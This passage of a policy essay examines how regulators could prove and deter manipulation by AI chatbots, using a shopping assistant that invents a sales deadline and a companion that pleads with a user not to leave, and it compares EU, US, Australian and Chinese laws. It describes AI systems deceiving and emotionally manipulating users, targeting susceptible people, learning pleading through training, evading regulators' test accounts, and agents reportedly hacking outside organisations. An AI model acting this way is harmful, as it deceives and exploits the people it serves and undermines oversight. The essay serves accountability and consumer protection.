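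She then has to find the right authority. That depends partly on who made the underlying model, which shoppers rarely know. Under the amended Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office's exclusive powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider. So if the retail site bought a finished assistant from the company that made the model, the AI Office would supervise that company and a national authority would supervise the site, and both would need the same evidence.

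The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires the complainant's name and a detailed description of the violation. It doesn't accept complaints about other EU laws, so the customer would have to take her stronger case, under consumer law, elsewhere. The man in Case B may not want to put his name to an account of his dependence on a companion, especially because companies normally have a right to see the evidence against them. Authorities therefore also need to open investigations on their own initiative.

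### Logs and instructions

To prove that the deadline was false and find out where it came from, an authority needs the conversation, the shop's price data, the system prompt used at the time and the model version. The customer may have saved the conversation, but the companies hold everything else.

EU authorities have considerable powers to obtain these records. Under Article 75a of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office may order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and national authorities may carry out inspections on its behalf. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, or about €27 million a day, could have to pay nearly €1.4 million for each day of delay.

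A regulator can't recover records that no longer exist, and data protection law encourages companies to delete conversations they no longer need. The records that remain may be split between companies, with the model's maker holding the text and the app company holding the user's profile. In a personalised product, the model may also have received notes about the user's earlier visits, which the user never saw and a transcript would leave out.

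Proving a pattern of violations means examining the private conversations of people who haven't complained. An authority can limit the intrusion by having the company search its logs for phrases such as "ends tonight", check the results against its price data and hand over only the conversations that conflict with that data. This works less well for a companion chatbot's pleas, which have no fixed wording and can't be checked against a database.

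### Testing the product

Officials can also pose as customers. EU product-safety law lets market surveillance authorities acquire samples under a false identity, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office all the powers of such an authority. If the assistant invents a deadline for every hesitant customer, a few test purchases will reveal it.

Personalised manipulation is harder to catch. If the assistant lies to 2% of customers, and the testers are perfectly representative of its customers, there is about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 testers will see a lie. If the assistant lies only to people who reveal that they are in debt, testers who never mention debt won't see the lie, however many there are.

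An assistant that changes weekly is also hard to test after the fact. If a customer used it in March and the authority finds no manipulation when testing it in December, the March version may still have manipulated the customer. The authority needs the old model and prompt, and somewhere to run them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can test general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and it can inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. It can also make the provider disable logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. These rules are for enforcing the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so an investigation under Article 5 would have to rely on the AI Office's other powers.

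Few people have the skills for this work. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. A panel of 60 outside experts supports the Office, and national authorities can ask the panel for help. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's fields, which include model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. It doesn't mention psychology or consumer behaviour, though a manipulation case would need expertise in both.

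### Evidence of design decisions

A company's internal documents could show that it chose to manipulate people. Suppose a company that makes AI companions found in an experiment that users stayed online longer when the chatbot pleaded with them, and then released the pleading version to everyone. That would be strong evidence that it used the technique purposefully. Even if nobody intended the manipulation, written warnings from staff would undermine a defence that the company had taken reasonable precautions.

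Insiders can tell an authority which documents to ask for. The AI Office has had a whistleblower tool since November 2025, and employees, contractors and shareholders can use it anonymously, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

However, if the model learned from users' ratings to plead, the company may never have decided to make it do so. If the company never measured pleading, its files will contain nothing incriminating, and the authority will have to argue that the company should have measured it.

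The app company and the model's maker can also blame each other. Testing the model with and without the app's system prompt would help show which is responsible. An app company can complain to the AI Office if its supplier breaks the rules for general-purpose models, for example by withholding technical information. But few start-ups will want to accuse a company their product depends on. PPC Land points out that the app company must give its name, and that the supplier can gain access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it.

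### How many customers did the assistant persuade?

Suppose the retail site in Case A shows the assistant to a random half of 2,000 customers. Of the 1,000 without it, 200 (20%) buy the washing machine. Of the 1,000 with it, 300 (30%) buy. If the assistant deters no one, about 200 of its 300 buyers would have bought anyway, and it made the difference for the other 100:

(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.30 = 1/3

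The data don't show which 100. Every buyer may sincerely believe that she would have bought anyway, or that she wouldn't have.

If the assistant does deter some customers, the share is higher than a third. For example, if it put off 50 people who would otherwise have bought, it must have persuaded 150 of its 300 buyers, or half.

This comparison measures the effect of the whole assistant, which may have persuaded many customers lawfully by explaining the machine's running costs. To isolate the effect of the lie, an authority should compare the assistant with an honest one. If 27% of customers buy when the assistant is honest, and again the lie deters no one, the false deadline caused only 30 of the 300 purchases, or one in ten. Using the wrong comparison would more than triple that estimate.

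### Can group evidence satisfy the law?

Evidence of an effect on a group of users should be enough for a fine. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that distort the behaviour of a person or a group, and the Commission accepts that an authority needn't show that anyone's behaviour changed. A large experiment in which a false deadline raised purchases from 27% to 30% would be better evidence of distortion than one customer's memory of why she bought.

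The company's best reply is that the ban also requires that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. An average across users is not a decision by any one of them, and the Commission's more relaxed interpretation is not binding. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, a court might require identifiable victims. But legislators probably did not want a rule under which a company that manipulated one person who kept a diary could be more likely to be punished than one that manipulated thousands of people who kept no record.

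The Act also doesn't specify whether harm must be "reasonably likely" for an individual user or across all of a product's users. Suppose a finance chatbot's manipulation raises the share of users who take out a risky loan from 2% to 3%, and one in ten of the extra loans ruins the borrower. Among 10,000 users, there will be about 100 extra loans and ten ruined borrowers. Any one user has only a 0.1% chance of being ruined this way, but the product will almost certainly ruin somebody. Judging the likelihood across all users makes more sense for a law that governs what companies may sell.

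Compensation is different because a civil court normally asks whether the particular customer would have bought anyway. If she has to show that the lie more likely than not changed her decision, a one-in-ten chance is far too low. All 300 buyers could therefore lose in court, even though the lie changed about 30 of their decisions.

Courts could instead award every buyer a share of the total loss. If each of the 30 overpaid by €80, the total is €2,400, or €8 for each of the 300 buyers. The company then pays the right amount, but most of the money goes to people who lost nothing. An authority enforcing the consumer-law ban on false deadlines avoids this problem because it doesn't have to prove that the deadlines affected any buyer.

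### Narrowing it down

Evidence about an individual customer can raise the probability that the lie affected her. If the customer wrote that she would wait until payday, then bought the machine three minutes after the assistant mentioned the deadline, she is much more likely to be one of the 30.

A company's targeting data could be even more useful. Suppose 20% of customers, susceptible or not, buy from an honest assistant. The company then has the assistant invent a deadline for only the most susceptible 2%, and 80% of them buy. The share of all customers who buy rises only to 21.2%, so the lie accounts for about 6% of all purchases. Among the targeted customers, it accounts for three-quarters of purchases. The manipulation would be hard to see in overall sales, but an authority that obtains the targeting data could prove that the lie probably changed the decision of each targeted customer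 who bought.

Authorities should also ask for the results of the company's own experiments, since online companies often test versions of a product against each other. If the company ran none, they can compare sales before and after it changed the system prompt. This is weaker evidence, because prices or the season may have changed too. An experiment with volunteers could isolate the effect of the false deadline, but it would have to use small stakes.

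In Case B, the authority would need to show that the companion's pleading made the man's life worse, and the company would reply that he was already lonely. Medical records and messages to friends could show when his sleep and social life deteriorated, if he agreed to share them. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar users who happened to get a version of the companion that didn't plead, but only the company is likely to have the data for this.

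### The decision and the appeal

Before imposing a fine, an authority has to present its findings and let the company respond. Article 75d of the AI Act gives companies procedural rights in the AI Office's investigations, and *Article 75c* sets time limits for bringing and enforcing cases. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains that national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. The company can appeal a national authority's decision to national courts and a Commission decision to the EU's courts.

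Jitse Goutbeek of the European Policy Centre argues that companies know it takes years to prove manipulation. The Commission had opened four investigations into TikTok since 2024, but by November 2025 it had reached a final decision in only one. That case concerned a programme that paid users for screen time, and TikTok had quickly withdrawn the programme.

The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act took about two years. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X's paid blue checkmark deceived users (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Anyone could see the checkmark, so a case about private conversations with an AI system would probably take longer.

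A chatbot that changes weekly will go through about 100 versions in two years, and the company will say that the offending version is no longer in use. A fine can still punish past conduct. To stop it happening again, the authority should order the company to change a behaviour rather than a version, for example by forbidding the chatbot to state any deadline that is not in the company's price data.

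### What authorities and courts have done

| Action | Result by early December 2026 | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No publicly reported decision | Manipulation |
| Commission's requests to model providers | No publicly reported finding or fine | Duties on general-purpose models |
| Italy against Replika | €5 million fine | Data protection |
| US inquiry into companions | No publicly reported penalty | Mainly child protection |
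| Chinese companion rules, since 15 July | No publicly reported penalty for manipulation or induced dependency | Manipulation and dependency |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled in January 2026 | Product safety |
| American states in Character.AI's bankruptcy | Formal notice filed in October 2026 | Consumer protection and privacy |

Regulators may have acted even though they have published no decisions. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that when the AI Office checks whether model providers comply, it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if these fail. A company could change its product after such a dialogue without the public hearing about it.

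In the first reported use of its new powers, the AI Office sent model providers requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the Office reportedly found insufficient. None of these reports suggests that the requests concern manipulation.

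On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the EU's stricter rules for very large online services (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). The Commission was already investigating X over its chatbot Grok, but for sexual deepfakes and other illegal content (The Independent, *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*).

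The clearest penalty against a companion company is Italy's €5 million fine against Replika. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the fine rested on the GDPR, with inadequate age checks among the reasons. The Italian authority therefore didn't have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone, and the company could correct every fault the decision identified and still have its companions plead with adults.

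The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It asked companies including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they limit harm to children and teenagers, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. A separate, much broader FTC investigation into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies became public in September 2026 (The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). Such acts could include manipulation, but no finding has been reported so far.

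Plaintiffs in American lawsuits have mostly treated chatbots as dangerous products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging negligence and dangerous design. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. They also promised new safety features for users under 18. A few days after the settlement, Garcia's law firm asked the FTC for its internal records on AI and children. Law Street Media suggests that the records could help future claimants show that companies should have foreseen the harm.

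State authorities have come closest to addressing manipulation itself. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* reports that 42 attorneys general warned in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" replies may violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies. They want any buyer of the business to deal with its safety and privacy problems, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. The case shows the limits of fines, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay one, and its characters and users' conversations may still pass to a new owner.

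The Chinese rules have clearly changed what companies offer, as the closures of user-made agents showed, but no public case reveals how a Chinese authority would prove induced dependency.

Authorities seem to choose the grounds that are easiest to prove. An investigator can show in an afternoon that an app has no working age check, but proving manipulation could take years.

### Making violations easier to prove

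The cheapest improvement would be to require companies to keep their old models and system prompts for a fixed period, and to record which ones produced each conversation. These records would usually contain little about users. Keeping the conversations too would help more, but would create a store of intimate information that thieves, police or the company itself might exploit.

Protecting the conversations would cost far more than storing them. If a conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, 100 million conversations a day for 180 days would fill 180 terabytes, which costs a few thousand euros a month to store. As a compromise, companies could delete the text but keep a digital fingerprint of each conversation, a short code calculated from its text. A customer who had saved her own copy could then prove that it was genuine.

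Regulators posing as users would threaten privacy least, because testers can invent the personal details they share. Companies may object that a tester who acts desperate enough can provoke almost any reply, so authorities should also test ordinary conversations and publish their scripts afterwards. The main problem is the staff time needed to test AI companions properly. Using 150 accounts for ten minutes a day over six months would take 4,500 hours. A language model could play the users more cheaply, but the company might learn to recognise it.

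Independent researchers could do some of this work. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to share data with approved researchers who study systemic risks, and this duty should apply to ChatGPT under its new status. Most companion apps are too small to be covered. Conversations are also very hard to anonymise, since people mention their names, jobs and illnesses. Researchers should therefore run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals, although setting this up would be expensive for a small company.

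Independent audits would happen more regularly than research, and the largest platforms already have to pay for one every year. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to look too closely. In *Digital Fairness Act: Why we need an ambitious DFA*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) criticise the platforms' own risk assessments, which tend to blame "bad actors" instead of examining designs that maximise engagement. To make auditors more independent, a regulator could assign them and charge companies for their work. It could limit the cost for small companies by requiring only a few basic checks, such as how an AI companion responds when users say goodbye. Auditors would also need to see some real conversations, preferably in a small sample that has names removed and can't be taken away.

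The most controversial proposal is to reverse the burden of proof. Albert and colleagues want traders to show that their designs don't exploit consumers' vulnerability, because the evidence is often hidden inside the product. A complete reversal would go too far, since no company can prove that its chatbot never manipulates anyone. It would also encourage companies to record more conversations to defend themselves, and small companies might need experiments they can't afford.

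A narrower version, which Albert and colleagues quote from earlier work by Micklitz and others, would shift the burden of proof only when there is already some sign of an unfair practice. Under a similar rule in EU consumer law, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the trader can't. In Case A, the customer's saved conversation would be enough to require the shop to prove that the discount really ended that night. In Case B, if test accounts showed that the companion pleads with users most times they say goodbye, the company would have to explain why and disclose its experiments. The authority should still have to prove the harm to the man, because the company may know no more than the authority about his sleep or his friendships.

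## Which approach should governments take?

Governments should ban a short list of manipulative tactics, require the makers of AI companions to test for and remove them, and protect adults as well as children. A regulator can enforce rules like these without a settled definition of manipulation or proof that anyone was harmed. Disclosure, lawsuits and a duty of loyalty to the user would each help with part of the problem.

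Several American states and Australia have passed laws since 2025 that try out some of these ideas. Nearly all of their rules on manipulation protect only minors.

### Tactics or outcomes

New York has the longest list of banned tactics. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot talks with a child under 18, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. These systems may not flatter minors, make emotional appeals to them, claim to feel human emotions or encourage them to keep conversations secret.

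Suppose the user in Case B is 15. The companion breaks this law as soon as it writes that it will be miserable without him. The state's attorney general would not have to show that he stayed up late or became dependent, and could ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation. A list can protect adults in the same way, as the EU's ban on false deadlines does in Case A. (New York's law does not cover Case A, because the customer is an adult and the law exempts customer-service assistants that can't discuss anything else.)

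A list works well only if each item describes something people can recognise and few would defend. Some items on New York's list don't meet that standard. The law bans replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so a 17-year-old who asks which opening of her essay is better may not get a straight answer. It also leaves "flattery" undefined. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in a report republished by Boston 25 News, that such wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council, a business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version, that the bill would in effect cut minors off from useful tools.

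New York's rule on chatbot memory could be dangerous. It bars chatbots from using anything about a minor's health or personal life that they learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. Unlike the EU's proposed KIDS Act, New York's law makes no express exception for safety, so a chatbot might have to ignore what a girl said about suicide the day before.

Lists also miss some tactics, such as the promise of "one more thing", which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment but is neither flattery nor clearly an emotional appeal. New York's attorney general can partly fix this by adding some features by regulation. Oregon and Washington chose narrower wording. According to Just Security, from January 2027 their laws will restrict specific tactics aimed at minors, including messages that simulate abandonment. The plea in Case B closely fits that description, and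 a legislature could easily extend the restriction to adults.

A ban on harmful outcomes can cover tactics that no legislator thought of, while still allowing harmless influence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to this approach, although its ban also depends on the use of a manipulative or deceptive technique. But an outcome-based ban hardly helps in Case A and may come too late in Case B. It makes more sense as a backstop for severe cases than as the main rule.

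### Design duties for companions

A design duty requires a company to build and maintain a safe product, rather than banning particular statements. California's first AI companion law, SB 243, requires little of operators. They must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, guard against content that encourages suicide, and remind minors to take breaks. KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that other states used SB 243 as a model and that technology companies helped write many of the bills. Some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

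California has since replaced SB 243's rules on minors with much stricter ones, known as Adam's Law. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially changing a companion chatbot. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, praising a child excessively or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. By default, a child's companion can't send push notifications, and use is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change the time limits. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

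California requires "reasonable measures", while New York bans the replies themselves. This difference matters because no training method can guarantee that a language model never flatters anyone. Suppose a company has reduced flattery to one in 10,000 conversations, and minors in New York have a million conversations a day with its chatbot. The company would still break New York's law 100 times a day, and could owe $2.5 million a day if each reply counted separately. In California, it could argue that its measures were reasonable. The Californian standard suits the technology better, but it is harder to enforce, because a regulator must know what good practice is before it can show that a company fell short. Publishing a minimum test, such as a maximum rate of pleading when simulated users say goodbye, would make that easier.

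Australia's Digital Duty of Care law, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that companies must assess their risks at least once a year and notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks. Fines can reach 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater.

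In October, the House of Representatives added chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy to the harms the bill covered. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) points out that the wording is narrower than the ban on intimate chatbots that headlines suggested, because the chatbot must also encourage or foster a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships". The Senate's reported changes concerned other matters, including a right to sue, so the clause presumably survived. It would not help the adult in Case B, and in a child's case, as under the EU's proposal, it would be unclear how to show that a design fosters dependence.

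The United States has no federal law on AI companions. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

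| Law | Whom it protects | Main method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users | Disclosure and suicide prevention | In force; Adam's Law replaces its rules on minors |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Minors | Reasonable design measures and audits | Signed; most duties begin on 1 July 2027 |
| New York's first companion law | All users | Suicide prevention and reminders that the companion is AI | In force |
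| New York, S. 9051-B | Minors | Banned features | Signed; begins on 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress | Mainly minors | Several competing bills | No law |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care | All users, with extra duties towards minors | General duty to prevent serious harm | Passed; main duties begin after about a year |

None of these laws clearly stops a companion from pleading with an adult, though the man in Case B might be better protected if he never proved his age. California allows operators to give everyone the children's protections instead of checking ages, and New York forbids the unsafe features for any user whose age the operator hasn't checked. A more direct solution would be to copy China's rule that a companion must not obstruct a user who wants to leave.

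### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must act in the interests of the people they serve. They know more than their clients, hear their secrets and give advice that clients can't easily check. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the American law professor Jack Balkin argued that digital companies that invite similar trust should owe their users similar duties. AI companions fit this argument better than most digital products, since they ask about people's lives and present themselves as friends.

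A duty of loyalty doesn't depend on proof of harm. Under the traditional rules, a lawyer who secretly profits from a client's affairs may have to hand over the profit even if the client lost nothing. A company that owed its users this duty could likewise have to give up what it earned by having an AI companion plead with them.

However, the analogy has several weaknesses. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company that makes its money from users' attention has a far deeper conflict of interest with them than a doctor has with a patient. They also pointed out that company directors owe duties to shareholders, but this objection is weaker, because directors must obey the law whatever shareholders want. Doctors also have licences, professional standards and a fairly clear goal, while nobody has defined what a general-purpose chatbot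 should aim to do for its users. A companion designed to be loyal might nag the man to go to bed, which he could reasonably resent. And as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, if a system can change what people want, the company behind it can always claim that it serves their wishes.

In Case A, it isn't clear who the client is. The assistant works for the seller, and loyalty to the customer would require it to recommend a rival's cheaper machine. Nobody expects this of a human salesman, who only has to be honest. A duty of loyalty makes more sense for a shopping agent the customer has chosen to act for her.

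A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would forbid a company from using a person's trust or confidences to benefit itself in ways that harm that person. It would rule out the plea in Case B without requiring the company to decide when the man should sleep. Courts might still need years to work out what this duty requires, so it should supplement specific bans rather than replace them.

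### Telling people who is talking and who pays

Telling people that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, though disclosure appeals to legislators because it leaves people free to choose. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) similarly found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

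An older experiment seems to contradict this. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot revealed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80% and customers ended the call sooner. The results may differ because people are more used to chatbots now, and also because the customers could hang up, whereas the people in the survey had agreed to read the message. If the second explanation is right, labels protect people mainly from AI that approaches them uninvited. They would do little in Cases A and B, where both users already know they are talking to an AI.

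Disclosing payment is more useful, because otherwise a user may have no way to discover that a recommendation is an advert. But it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may have eased the advisers' consciences, which would not happen with a chatbot, but one trained to maximise sales might still learn to push harder after showing the notice. Both kinds of disclosure are worth requiring because they cost companies little, as long as companies can't use them as a defence for what the chatbot says afterwards.

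### Audits, incentives and lawsuits

Testing before release could prevent harm in both cases, since an auditor who tried the real products would soon find the false deadline and the plea. Adam's Law requires independent child safety audits every two years, starting by January 2029. Operators must also send the state's attorney general a summary of each audit and publish a shorter version, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt from this reporting until 2032. Two other laws set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Passing an audit proves little about tactics the auditor didn't look for, or about later versions of the chatbot. Auditors should therefore test the product themselves and check that the company tests every significant change.

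Legislators could also make manipulation less profitable by stopping companies from training companions to maximise the time people spend with them, or from paying a sales assistant's supplier for each sale. Such rules are attractive because nobody has to judge individual replies. In Case A, a supplier on a flat fee would gain nothing directly from the lie, though the seller still would. In Case B, a company that couldn't train its companion to prolong conversations would still want the man to renew his subscription.

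Broad limits would hurt good products. A company that makes an AI language tutor, for example, needs to know whether pupils come back. A narrower rule could forbid companies from rewarding a system during training for prolonging a conversation after the user has tried to leave. This would put almost no burden on honest companies, but a regulator would need access to training records to enforce it.

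Liability after harm lets victims recover their losses without requiring governments to decide in advance what is safe. A review reported by KERA News found at least 75 American lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. ACS's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that Meta recently agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims that it had targeted young people with features designed to keep them engaged.

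Lawsuits deter companies much less when each victim loses only a little money. Suppose false deadlines cost 3,000 customers €80 each, and 1% of them claim the money back. The company takes €240,000 and repays €2,400. Courts would have to award 100 times each claimant's loss to remove the profit. Adam's Law doesn't solve this, because it allows lawsuits over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000 per child. Australia's law allows people to sue as a group, which helps with small losses. In Case B, the man would still have to prove that the pleading caused his problems.

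Relying on existing consumer law is the cheapest option, and in Case A it should be enough. It can also cover much more than false deadlines. Boston 25 News reported that eight American states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. But consumer law is a much less certain remedy in Case B, and it normally doesn't cover political persuasion.

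| Option | Case A | Case B | Needs a general definition of manipulation? | Needs proof of individual harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning listed tactics | Covered if the list includes false deadlines | Covered if the list includes pleading | No | No |
| Banning harmful outcomes | Harm too small | Covered if the harm is serious | In the AI Act, yes | Harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Design duties for companions | Outside them | Covered if they protect adults | No | No |
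| Duty of loyalty | Fits badly | Fits well | No, but needs some idea of the user's interests | No |
| Disclosure | Little help | Little help | No | No |
| Testing and audit | Could find the lie | Could find the plea | No, but needs a list of things to test | No |
| Limits on incentives | Weaker reason to lie | Weaker reason to plead | No | No |
| Liability after harm | Loss too small to sue over alone | Cause hard to prove | No | Yes |
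| Existing consumer law | Already illegal in the EU | Uncertain | Not for listed practices | Not for listed practices |

### Adults who want a companion

Many adults enjoy their AI companions and would say that the state should not choose their friends. Just Security cites research in which even brief conversations with chatbots eased loneliness, especially among isolated older people. Banning companions for adults would take something valuable from people who may have little other company.

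Protecting these people doesn't have to conflict with their autonomy. The man in Case B had decided to go to bed, and a rule against pleading would make that easier. A compulsory two-hour limit would override his decision on nights when he wanted to stay up. The first kind of rule is much easier to justify for adults, but compulsory limits may be reasonable for children.

Some adults may want a companion that protests when they leave, because they are acting out a romance or a drama. The law could allow this if the user asks for it in advance, can stop it with a single word, and is never asked to turn it on. The hardest case is someone who is already dependent and sincerely wants to continue. They may be the best judge of their own life, or the companion may have damaged their judgement. Warnings and help with cutting down seem better than closing their account, since losing the companion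 suddenly might hurt them more.

### Free speech and useful persuasion

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge said only that she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule. Even if a program has no right to speak, its developers and users may have rights of their own.

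In the United States, some rules are much more likely than others to survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so governments can ban false sales deadlines. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a ban on lies by campaign chatbots might fail in the same way. Rules meant to protect children can fail too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

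New York's new law looks legally vulnerable because it depends heavily on what the chatbot says. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups quickly called it unconstitutionally vague. Rules about push notifications, exit buttons and training rewards are probably easier to defend, because they concern how the product works.

Strict rules could also suppress persuasion that helps people, such as the AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A law that limited how much a chatbot may change people's minds would ban those conversations but allow lies that fail to persuade. Rules should therefore concern the method of persuasion rather than its strength. A health chatbot could still tell a smoker bluntly how likely he is to get cancer, but it couldn't make up the figure.

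### When governments do the manipulating

A state that decides what counts as manipulation can apply that label to its critics. China's companion rules ban emotional manipulation and politically forbidden content in the same article. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Digital Duty of Care "a blank check for political censorship", according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

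His charge was stronger against the first draft, which would have let ministers define harmful content. The communications minister, Anika Wells, says in The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* that the government removed that clause, and that the law concerns what platforms do, not what people say. That distinction is useful for autoplay but less reassuring for chatbots, because most of what they do is produce text.

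Governments may also leave themselves out of the rules. New York's law applies to a "person, partnership, association, firm, or business entity", which doesn't clearly include a public agency. EU consumer law covers only traders. The AI Act covers public authorities but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A health ministry's chatbot could frighten people with invented statistics, and a ruling party could present its propaganda as public information.

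Public bodies should have to obey the same list of banned tactics as companies. They should also publish their chatbots' system prompts and any request they make for a company to change what its model says about politics. Courts or a regulator independent of ministers should decide individual cases. Specific rules, such as a ban on false deadlines, also provide some protection, because a minister can easily call a protest movement's arguments manipulative but would have trouble describing them as a false deadline.

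### How the options fit together

Governments should start with the list of banned tactics, because it is the easiest to enforce. It could include false deadlines, false claims of scarcity, invented emergencies, and pleas or threats when someone tries to leave. Regulators should be able to prove each violation using only the conversation and perhaps some company records. A general clause on deceptive or manipulative practices could cover close variants, with lower penalties at first, since companies can't always tell in advance what it forbids.

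If governments ban a list of tactics, companies will find others, sometimes without meaning to, because training reinforces whatever still works. Design duties and testing cover the tactics that the list misses. Makers of AI companions should have to measure how their products respond when users try to leave, fix any problems they find and keep the results. These records would help the regulator update the list and help victims prove their claims in court. Small companies should have to run the same few basic tests as large ones.

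In Case A, the list makes the lie illegal, and a fine based on the company's total gain removes the profit it would keep if it faced only individual lawsuits. In Case B, the list forbids the plea, and the required testing should reveal whether the companion has switched to subtler tactics. If the company kept one of those tactics because it was profitable, the duty of loyalty applies. The ban on serious harm can still be used if these measures fail and the man becomes ill.

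Two gaps would remain. The first is that someone can become dependent on a companion chatbot that is merely kind, patient and always available, and no list of tactics will cover that. The second is political chatbots, because the rules that would best protect voters from false claims are also the ones a government could most easily use against its opponents. For elections, a safer first step would be to require campaigns to disclose who runs a chatbot and to keep a public copy of its instructions, so that journalists and rivals can expose what it tells people.
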